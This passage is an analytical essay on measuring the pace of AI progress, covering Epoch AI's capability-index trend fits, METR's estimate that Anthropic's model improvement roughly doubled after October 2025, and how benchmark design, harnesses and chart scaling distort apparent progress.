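Epoch AI's first analysis required the two lines to meet at the breakpoint. It therefore allowed a slope change (a lasting change in the growth rate) but not a level shift (a one-time jump after which the old rate may continue). The difference matters a lot for forecasts. Suppose an index grows 8 points a year and then jumps 7 points in a month. After two more years at the old rate, it is 23 points above its level before the jump. If the rate had doubled instead, the index would have gained 32 points in those two years, and the gap would keep widening.

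OpenAI's release of o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024 is an obvious candidate for a jump. They were the first widely known reasoning models, which write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. The table shows four refits of Epoch AI's 17 record-setting models.

| Description of the trend | Points a year before | Points a year after | Jump | Squared error | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
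| One straight line | 10.9 | 10.9 | none | 237 | 50.4 |
| Two lines that meet in April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | none | 138 | 47.0 |
| One slope with a jump on 12 September 2024 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 7.1 | 161 | 46.7 |
| Two separate lines from 12 September 2024 | 8.3 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 133 | 46.3 |

A jump with no acceleration does about as well on the BIC as an acceleration with no jump. The BICs in the last two rows don't count the break date as a parameter, because it was taken from the release of the reasoning models. Counting it would add 2.8 to each, which would put the April break slightly ahead. All three descriptions clearly beat the single line, so something changed in 2024, but 17 observations are too few to show what kind of change it was.

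This also helps to explain the early date. Lines that have to meet can't represent a jump in September, so the best fit starts the steep line some months earlier. If the lines must meet on 12 September instead, the squared error rises by only 15%, and the later slope is still 1.85 times the earlier one, the same ratio as with the April break.

The least-squares fit gives every model the same weight, which hides some evidence for a slope change. In the last row, about four fifths of the squared error comes from three early models: DeepMind's Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The eight record-setters from o1-mini onwards lie close to their line of 13.5 points a year, so their rate is fairly clear, but the earlier rate is uncertain.

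### Testing eight curves on later data

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI judged curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them. It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indices it built, one from mathematics benchmarks and one from version 2 of WeirdML.

It fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, and another was a line that could bend, with the BIC used to choose whether to include a bend. A third, the "reasoning split", used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allows both a jump and a new slope. The other five were smooth curves that get steeper over time, ranging from slight acceleration to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

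Epoch AI tested the curves with an expanding window. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors on models released afterwards. It then added one observation at a time, refitting the curve and measuring the errors again, until it reached the end of the series. Each step roughly simulates making a forecast at that date. Epoch AI measured errors over several periods but decided in advance to rely mainly on the six months after each cut-off. Choosing the period beforehand prevents a researcher from picking whichever one favours a preferred curve.

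Epoch AI also repeated the tests with the data prepared in four ways. In one, it drew a line between successive record-setters and took a value for every day, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. It then checked whether leaving out a single observation, or a tenth of the daily data, would change which curve ranked first.

The reasoning split performed best overall on the ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index. It showed a one-time jump, followed by growth about two to three times as fast as for non-reasoning models. But several accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. The report's evidence that progress sped up is stronger than its evidence that progress now follows a new straight line.

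WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models on this test get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such restrictions. The WeirdML data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a change of slope would be hard to detect.

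The success of the reasoning split depends partly on hindsight. In June 2024 nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models, because OpenAI had not yet released any, and few people would have known to group them separately. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend from the start of September 2024, a date they chose because it was the worst possible moment for a forecast. Their forecast was slightly too low over the following year, and every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

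The property the label describes may not be the cause, either. Epoch AI points out that developers began using more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning in the same few months. Splitting the models by either practice would group many of them the same way.

### Fourteen points a year against six

Epoch AI later refitted the two separate lines with data accessed on 1 September 2026. The reasoning line covers 13 record-setting models, from o1-mini to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 of June 2026, and rises 14 points a year. The non-reasoning line covers ten models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and rises 6 points a year. When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, which is almost nine months of progress at the non-reasoning line's rate.

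The slower rate was 8 points a year in the first analysis and 6 in the later one, partly because the starting dates differ. The first analysis starts with Gopher in December 2021. The later one leaves out everything before 2023 and starts with GPT-4, which Epoch AI considers the first genuinely frontier model in its standard data.

GPT-4 is a landmark that makes the following years look slow. It scored 126.2, about three points above the trend line that Epoch AI later fitted. No model in the index beat it until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, almost a year later, and then only by 0.3 points. Without GPT-4, the scores of the other nine non-reasoning models rise 10.8 points a year instead of 6.4, and reasoning models improve 1.3 times as fast as non-reasoning ones instead of 2.2 times.

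Either starting point can skew the comparison. Counting from GPT-4 includes a year in which the record hardly rose, though that year is a legitimate part of the history. If the count starts from Claude 3 Opus, it begins at the end of the pause, just as other developers were catching up with and overtaking OpenAI, and covers only twelve months of data. The jump in September 2024 is about the same size either way, 4.7 points with GPT-4 and 4.9 without it, so it is better established than the claim that progress has been twice as fast since then.

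The nine models also help to explain the April breakpoint. Non-reasoning models were already improving faster by the spring of 2024 than they had the year before, and a bent-line fit includes the end of that earlier pause in the acceleration.

### Checking the rates against GPT-6 Astra

The rates from before and after the break lead to different forecasts, which can be checked against the scores of later models. GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025, is a good starting point because it held the record and lay almost exactly on the reasoning line, with a score of 154.7 from Epoch AI. The next table extends three rates from that score to the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 266 days later. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167.

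| Rate | Points a year | Forecast | Too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 8 | 160.5 | 6.5 |
| Average from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 Pro | 10.5 | 162.4 | 4.6 |
| After April 2024 | 15 | 165.6 | 1.4 |

The recent rate came closest, though it was still a little too slow. This also counts against the pure jump, which fitted the 2021–2025 data about as well as a slope change. If growth had returned to 8.8 points a year after September 2024, as the pure jump implies, GPT-6 Astra should have scored about 161.

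Differences between editions of the index don't change the ranking of the forecasts. The 1 September data give GPT-5.2 Pro a score of 155.1 instead of 154.7, which would raise all three forecasts by 0.4. The score for the ordinary version of GPT-5.2 changed more, from 152.0 in the first analysis to 153.3. Changes of about a point are much smaller than the five-point gap between the slowest and fastest forecasts, but they are nearly as large as the error in the forecast based on the recent rate, so that error isn't evidence of further acceleration.

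The end date matters much more. On the day before GPT-6 Astra came out, the record was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5, and two strong models released in July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, had fallen just short of it. Extrapolating the average rate since GPT-4 gave 162.4, so that rate would have looked more accurate than 15 points a year if checked that day, but less accurate a day later.

One reason to prefer the later check is that Epoch AI fits its lines to models that set records on release. The lines therefore predict the score of the next record-setter, and the record on an ordinary day is usually lower. But the choice of day shows that a single comparison can't settle much. The reasoning line, which Epoch AI fitted to models up to June 2026, gives 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra's score is well inside that interval, but 162.4 is inside it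 too. It would take several more record-setters to distinguish a pace of 15 points a year from 12 or 18.

### Whether a point is always worth the same

Calling progress "twice as fast" assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the index. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this follows from its assumption that test scores rise with capability along a logistic curve. Models scored between 104 and 127 on the index before the April 2024 break, and between 127 and 154 after it. If a point in the upper range represented about half as much improvement as one in the lower range, there would have been no acceleration. Other curves could fit the test scores reasonably well while spacing the models differently, and the test scores alone can't establish which spacing is right.

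The choice of benchmarks could also produce an apparent speed-up. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that one number can't capture every skill. They found that Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that requires interpreting images.

If models steadily gained 15 points a year in mathematics and programming and 1 point a year in everything else, an index that weighted the two equally would rise 8 points a year. If new benchmarks then moved all the weight to mathematics and programming, the index would rise 15 points a year, even though models were improving no faster. The ECI isn't a simple weighted average, and its benchmarks did not change that completely, but a milder shift could explain part of the measured acceleration. The straight line on WeirdML, a test that stayed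 the same, is consistent with this explanation.

METR's time horizons provide some independent support, because they are measured in a natural unit, minutes of human work, and also grew faster after 2024. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so 8 points a year would mean a doubling about every 7.5 months, and 15 points a year would mean one about every 4 months. But METR's tasks are also mainly technical, so both measures could exaggerate the general speed-up in the same way.

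Comparing models only by their order avoids the problem of units. When o1-mini came out in September 2024, it scored higher than every earlier model in the index, and no non-reasoning model beat it until GPT-4.5 more than five months later. Stretching or squeezing the scale would not change that order, although a different mix of benchmarks might. The order supports a jump in September 2024, but it can't show how much faster reasoning models improved afterwards, because comparing rates requires units that are equal across the scale.

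## METR's finding that Anthropic's progress doubled after October 2025

The acceleration that Epoch AI dates to 2024 concerns record-setting models from the whole field. On 5 November 2026, METR reported a later acceleration at one company, Anthropic. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its Claude models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Those nineteen months are the baseline, so anything unusual about them changes the multiple.

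### Inside access and redacted evidence

Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on an assessment inside Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount and internal surveys.

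In exchange, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR kept the right to say whether its findings depended on the removed parts, and the findings did depend on them. METR had submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the reply of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

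thezvi suspects that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published one. METR's own summary, which appears in German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, gives less reason to think so. It describes much of the redacted material as open to several plausible interpretations, and adds that researchers at both METR and Anthropic are very unsure how to combine it.

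METR published several estimates of the acceleration:

| Estimate | What METR compared |
|---|---|
| About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) | The pace in October 2026 with that of March 2024 to October 2025, as judged by staff from all the evidence |
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | Growth in Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 with growth before |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same index, under other choices of analysis |
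| 1.4 | The same index, with models from all developers |

Press reports and commentators have confused two ranges for the acceleration. thezvi's summary calls 1.3 to 3 a confidence interval, but METR gave it only as a range of values that would not surprise its staff. The calculated 95% interval, 1.5 to 2.8, applies only to the benchmark index. Changing the analysis lowers the bottom of that interval to 1.1 and hardly moves the top, so the acceleration could be smaller than the interval suggests.

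### Anthropic's index and the October break

The benchmark index is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of how it works, describes AECI as using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, combined with Epoch AI's public data. Few scores link the internal tests to the public ones, so a model's AECI score isn't directly comparable with its ECI score.

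To detect an acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and compares their slopes. Stretching or shifting the whole scale leaves the ratio of the slopes unchanged. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an analysis from spring 2026, Todd repeats a claim that Anthropic anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and so published scores that were too high. That error would not change the ratio, but a different mix of tests could. Todd's best guess is that AECI contains more programming and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, while mathematics drives the upper end of Epoch AI's index.

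METR puts the break between its two trend lines in October 2025, a few weeks before the release of Claude Opus 4.5 and about six months before that of Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, so the later line includes both. Moving the break to April 2026 would shift Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, to the earlier line and leave only half a year of data for the later one. The earlier line would become steeper if those two models were already above the old trend.

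The reference period begins in March 2024, the month Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, the first model in Epoch AI's index to beat GPT-4. Counting from that month leaves out the leap that Claude 3 Opus made over Anthropic's earlier models, which tends to lower the baseline rate of progress. METR doesn't always use this starting date. In a sentence quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, it equates the past year's benchmark progress with that of the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

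METR itself lists an unusually low growth rate from 2023 to 2025 among the reasons why it may be overstating the acceleration, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The effect is simple to calculate:

acceleration = recent rate / earlier rate

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum post about METR's chart, puts the recent slope at about 29 points a year. A ratio of 1.9 then implies an earlier rate of about 15. Keeping the recent rate fixed and changing only the norm gives:

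| Earlier rate, points a year | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| 12 | 2.4 |
| 15 | 1.9 |
| 18 | 1.6 |
| 21 | 1.4 |

If the normal pace was 21 points a year and Anthropic was progressing unusually slowly before October 2025, more than half of the apparent speed-up disappears, even though what the company achieved in 2026 stays the same.

An error in the October 2025 score changes the rates both before and after that date. Suppose Anthropic's models gained 24 points in the nineteen months to October 2025 and 29 in the following year. The rates are 15 and 29 points a year, and the ratio is 1.9. If the tests had understated the October 2025 model by 3 points, the true gains would be 27 and 26 points, and the ratio would fall to 1.5. (Lines fitted to many models are less sensitive to one bad score, but not to a whole group of understated ones.) Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating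 AI development amid slowdown calls*, report a similar caveat from METR that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the latest number look bigger.

### One company or the whole field

The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the gap. One is the understatement just described, and the other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In that case, competitors' scores may have exaggerated how good the best models were before October 2025, and 1.4 would underestimate the real change.

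Another, more ordinary explanation is that Anthropic was behind and caught up. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, thinks this accounts for much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record. For example, a company's models might score 10 points below the frontier while both improve by 15 points a year. If the company catches up over the next year, its models gain 25 points, 1.7 times their old rate, even though the frontier has not sped up. After that, they can only improve as fast as the frontier, unless the company pulls ahead.

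Epoch AI's index gives some support to this view. The record score on the index rose by about 17 points a year between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, compared with 14 or 15 before. The field's progress therefore sped up by a factor of less than 1.3 in nearly the same period. However, the index includes only publicly known models, while METR also saw Anthropic's unreleased ones.

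### What three months could show

Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, asked in the spring whether an acceleration had already begun. Claude Opus 4.6 had followed Opus 4.5 in less than three months, and Mythos Preview came two months later. Mythos Preview looked like about six months of progress in two months on AECI, but it was roughly on the existing trend by outside estimates on Epoch AI's scale.

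Todd considered four explanations:

- The score might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have caught up on tests where it had lagged.
- Anthropic might have increased training compute by an amount it could not repeat. (Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times larger.)
- Models might be learning general skills for long tasks, in which case the acceleration should continue.
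- AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they progressed three times as fast.

Todd found the first two most plausible but concluded that it was too early to tell. The fourth looked weak given estimates of the productivity gain. Anthropic's staff put their gain from Mythos Preview at fourfold, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated 1.6-fold. Todd calculated that a 1.6-fold gain in labour productivity would speed up overall progress only about 1.2-fold, because research also requires compute.

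Caution was right because the window was so short. At 15 points a year, normal progress over two months is 2.5 points. If a model scores 2.5 points too high by luck, the apparent pace doubles when measured over two months but rises by only a sixth when measured over a year.

Some of the evidence Todd wanted to wait for has since arrived, and it is mixed. Todd expected Mythos Preview to have an 80% time horizon of about six hours if the AECI score was a good guide. METR measured four hours, which is less than that but far above the one hour Todd gives for Opus 4.6. Todd's second explanation is now harder to defend as an account of the whole year, because METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. METR also had scores for several later models, so its case no longer depends on Mythos Preview alone.

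### A jump with Mythos and a smaller change of slope

dprkay proposes that Mythos brought a substantial one-time jump and that Anthropic then progressed moderately faster, partly by using Mythos internally. Epoch AI found the same combination of a jump and a steeper slope when reasoning models appeared in 2024. In dprkay's version, the slope after the jump is 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new line ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, raises this to 1.69.

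These figures are only illustrative, because dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's published graph without having the data behind it. But they show how much a single jump can contribute to a doubling. A jump of 4 points followed by growth of 25 points a year adds 29 points in the first year, and so does growth of 29 points a year with no jump. If the earlier rate was 15 points a year, both look like a near-doubling to someone who sees only the first year. In the second year, the forecast is 25 points with the jump and 29 without it.

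A jump with no change of slope departs much further from METR's conclusion. thezvi thinks this reading was defensible while people had only the public models, but that Anthropic's internal models rule it out. METR learned of three internal models, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic's description of the model's abilities and risks) had given an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae attributes METR's higher figure of 1.9 to the newer unreleased models.

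dprkay agrees that METR's data rebut a jump alone. Adding unreleased models requires some care with dates, however. If a chart places released models at their launch and unreleased ones at the end of training, the newest models appear too early relative to the others. At 29 points a year, a two-month difference is worth almost 5 points, about as much as the jump in the example above.

Because of the unreleased models, a single line since October 2025 may also understate the current pace. dprkay favours the hypothesis that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. The line would then average a slower period with a faster one. METR also says it may be underestimating the acceleration, partly because some growth rates have recently increased further. But the evidence for a second speed-up comes from very few models, and the result depends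 on which model families are included. When dprkay leaves out the Mythos models, the others improve by almost 35 points a year. That rate can't last, because they would soon overtake the Mythos models, which are improving more slowly. dprkay suspects that the smaller models are catching up by learning from Mythos.

### The twofold threshold

The difference between 1.6 and 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's public statements treat this as a doubling of the pace of research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, read the assessment alongside the policy and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

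A twofold threshold also needs a baseline. The 2024 version of the policy used the average rate of progress from early 2018 to early 2024, and its threshold was two years of progress at that rate within a single year. It measured progress in effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra compute. METR's reference period begins where that baseline ends. If Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in 2024, as Epoch AI's bent line suggests for the field, another 1.9-fold increase would make it about 3.8 times the older pace. This comparison is rough because the units differ, but a company could be just under the threshold with a baseline starting in 2024 and far over it with one starting in 2018.

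Anthropic's August 2026 risk report used yet another baseline, the pace that research would have without AI. The company considered its research significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast, Benzinga (2026) reports, and it had lowered its confidence in that judgement because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements. A pace twice that of 2024–25 need not contradict this. METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. If the earlier pace was 1 and the present pace is 2, AI then supplies 0.8 of the increase, and without it the pace would be 1.2. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7. With the same 80% share, the overall pace would have to reach 2.7 times its earlier level before AI alone doubled it. (AI already helped somewhat before October 2025, so the speed-up compared with no AI at all is a little higher.)

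The 80% figure is a weak basis for a decision. METR calls it substantially uncertain and thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. dprkay points out that two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and that another's favoured explanation is a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted. In informal polls in October, employees using the strongest internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because individual productivity does not translate directly into company-wide progress. METR had raised similar objections in May, when its review of Anthropic's February risk report found that the report's staff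 survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions (METR, 2026).

The public and private versions of the August report also differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the public version as saying "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

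METR is right about the wording, since nobody can measure this quantity precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. For the same reason, METR's central estimate of 1.9 doesn't show that Anthropic is still below 2. The estimate's interval extends well below and well above 2.

Anthropic's own published estimates were rising in the autumn. thezvi gives the figure in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 as at least 1.5, compared with 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and METR's 1.9. The first figure is a lower bound, and METR's includes models that the Haiku 5.5 figure did not, so the three don't show that progress sped up by a quarter in six weeks. McCandlish promised another report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis and its position under the policy. That analysis will depend as much on the reference period Anthropic chooses as on its newest scores.

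### Benchmarks and ordinary research work

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Naam argues that such tasks badly misrepresent real work. Forecasts that convert capability scores into METR-style time horizons exceed the 80% horizon on real tasks by about 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. The original scenario of *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, overshoots by more than 100 times.

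A constant gap would only postpone the forecasts. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would be a delay of about twenty months if the horizon doubles every four months. METR also expected some gap, because a specialist can often finish a task in their field much faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is widening, which would mean the benchmark gives the wrong rate of progress as well as the wrong level. Consistent with that concern, METR reported in its capability update of 20 November that models were weak at research tasks without a clear success condition.

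Naam's data don't directly contradict METR's ratio, though. They come from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has not published comparable figures, an omission Naam calls irresponsible. METR's ratio also compares Anthropic's pace only with its own earlier pace. If the length of ordinary research tasks that Claude can handle reliably used to double every three years and now doubles every eighteen months, then METR is right that the pace doubled and Naam is right that growth is slow.

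Naam's evidence of slow growth at OpenAI also covers a short window, from June to October 2026. Todd thought three months were too few to establish an acceleration, and four are not much better for establishing that real work is falling further behind. The rough fit to OpenAI's longer series from March also showed slow growth at 80% success, but not at 50%.

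## Scores counted from a benchmark's launch or from the previous model

News about AI progress usually reports scores on single benchmarks and counts from the benchmark's release or from the company's previous model. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI introduced GPT-5 to software developers with a score of 96.7% on a test of using software tools, which it described as "released just 2 months ago". Two months is the age of the test, and models may have been getting better at such work for years before it came out, so the progress may have been slower than it sounds.

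A benchmark's launch is an unusual starting date because researchers build new benchmarks when current models score too high on the old ones. They want the first scores to be low and have several ways to ensure this.

### Filtering questions against current models

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 expert-level questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, who competed for $500,000 in prizes. The organisers first tested each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. A multiple-choice question passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that passed. Human experts then chose the final set from these.

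Leading models at the time scored over 90% on MMLU, an older test of academic knowledge. On the new Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. The highest score was 13.4%, from o3-mini on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design". They think models scored above zero because their answers vary from one attempt to the next, and they warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

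Filtering out questions that certain models can answer lowers those models' scores more than other models' scores. Suppose two equally good models can each answer 40 of 100 candidate questions, including 30 that both can answer. If we remove everything the first model can answer, 60 questions remain. The first model scores 0%, while the second can answer 10 of the 60 and scores 17%. If the second model came out later, the benchmark would show a gain of 17 points even though the two models are equally good.

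The filter also tends to keep questions with wrong official answers, since a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation that Phan and colleagues cite, judged in July 2025 that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Such errors keep even an excellent model well below 100%, so progress can look slower near the top of the scale.

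Scores would rise unevenly even without any filtering. Epoch AI's capability index uses an S-shaped curve to relate ability to test scores. On that curve, with a benchmark slope of 0.1, a model that starts at 5% and gains 15 points of capability a year would score 19%, 51%, 83% and 96% over the next four years. Its progress would seem to be speeding up after two years and slowing down after four, although its capability rose by the same amount each year.

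### ARC-AGI-3 from March to September 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them finished every level and a player making random moves won a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. Neither requirement excludes games that current models can play. However, the foundation's earlier report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives "easy for humans, hard for AI" as the design aim for every version of the benchmark, so the foundation still intended first scores to be low.

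When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, at 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for Opus 5 on 24 July. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

That is a 125-fold rise in less than six months, but the multiple means very little. The rise is more than 300-fold counting from GPT-5.4, which scored 0.20% at launch, and more than 600-fold counting from xAI's Grok 4.20, which scored 0.10%. In all three cases, the score rose by about 62 percentage points.

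The scoring rule also exaggerates the multiple. For each level a model completes, its score is

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

with a small bonus for beating the human count. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and the foundation stops a model after about five times the human count. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third. A model that finished the first level of every such game, using 3.7 times as many actions as a person, would score 0.5% overall. The launch score is therefore compatible with a clumsy but real ability to start every game.

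ARC-AGI-3 scores rose 62 points in half a year, and results on the first ARC-AGI test suggest that this was more than the usual jump after a launch. That test came out in 2019. The winner of its 2020 competition scored about 20%, and the best entry in the 2024 competition reached only 53.5%. Since a new test that is hard for AI can stay hard for years, the rise on ARC-AGI-3 shows that leading models got much better at learning unfamiliar games, at least in the form the benchmark presents them.

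These scores don't show that AI in general improved nearly that fast. The record on Epoch AI's index rose only modestly faster in 2026 than before. ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result a step change but does not claim that the model is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is open-ended.

### The effect of the harness

A harness is the software that shows a model each screen of the game and passes its moves back. In March, the model's whole reply carried over to its next turn. In September, ARC Prize's Standard harness carried over the notes the model selected. The two setups, as described, are similar enough that 0.50% and 62.7% are the fairest pair of scores to compare.

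OpenAI instead announced that GPT-6 Astra had saturated the benchmark at 99.9%. That score comes from a second harness, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Comparing it with the launch score therefore reflects changes in both the model and the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the rise to 62.7% as the one the benchmark supports, and still calls that jump enormous.

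OpenAI had objected to the official ARC-AGI-3 setup in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing old messages raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that it leaves provider-specific settings out of the official scores to keep comparisons fair.

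Both positions are reasonable for comparing models on a single day, but the standard setup also makes progress harder to measure. A model that writes good notes loses less when the harness discards its reasoning, and ARC Prize found GPT-6 Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. Some of the rise since March may therefore come from better note-taking, which is a useful skill but a narrower one than learning new games.

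A launch also gives developers a target. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened with the first two ARC-AGI tests, intentionally or not. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' number code for colours, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The foundation made the private ARC-AGI-3 games different from the public ones to limit this effect.

By the end of a benchmark's life, the record score can hardly rise. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in December with a provider's own setup. The record under that setup was already 99.9% in September, so it could rise by only 0.1 points after that, however much the models improved.

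### Charts that begin at the first score

A popular chart of AI progress puts many benchmarks on one scale. Douwe Kiela and colleagues drew it in 2021, and Our World in Data, a statistics website, publishes a version. It sets the first AI score on each benchmark at −100 and human performance at 0:

scaled score = −100 × (human score − AI score) / (human score − first AI score)

Every curve in the chart starts at the same height, whether the first model did very badly or nearly as well as a person. The chart clearly shows when AI passed people on each test. The curves for recent tests tend to look steeper, but this doesn't necessarily mean that AI is improving faster.

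Epoch AI's scores on a set of mock mathematics competition problems show how much the choice of first model matters. The table scales the scores twice, treating full marks as human performance. One column starts with GPT-4, and the other starts with o1-preview, as if the test had been released at the same time as that model.

| Model | Raw score | Scaled from GPT-4 | Scaled from o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
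| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1% | −100 | |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 7% | −94 | |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 31% | −70 | −100 |
| o1, December 2024 | 73% | −27 | −39 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 91% | −9 | −13 |

AI covers 91% of the distance from GPT-4's score to the human level in 29 months. If the count starts at o1-preview's score instead, AI covers 87% of the distance in 11 months, so the average slope is two and a half times as steep. The later start leaves out the slow year after GPT-4 and treats the smaller gap that remains as the full 100%.

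The human level is a choice too. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, meaning that for each game at least two people did. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public set. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% becomes −37 on the chart's scale if human performance is 100%, and +31 if it is 48%. (The second figure is only rough, because the 62.7% comes from harder, private games.)

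### Old models on new questions

Testing every model on the same new benchmark can understate the ability of older models and exaggerate progress since their release. Suppose a benchmark asks about programming tools released in 2025. A model trained in 2022 will do badly, partly because it has never seen those tools. If researchers had given each model questions from its own time, the older models would have done better and the trend would have been flatter.

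New benchmarks can also be so hard that they don't distinguish between old models. GPT-4 and the much smaller Llama 3-8B both score 1% on the mock mathematics problems. Someone who had only those scores would think the two models were equally good.

Combining many benchmarks into one index reduces both problems, because old models can be scored partly on tests that were informative when those models came out. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the version of the capability index on the same Epoch AI page puts it at 125.7, nine points above Llama 3-8B.

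Averaging dozens of benchmarks into an index does little to remove a bias that most of them share. If most new benchmarks filter their questions against the leading models of the time, those models will look somewhat worse than they are and their successors somewhat better.

### GPT-5 compared with o3 and with GPT-4

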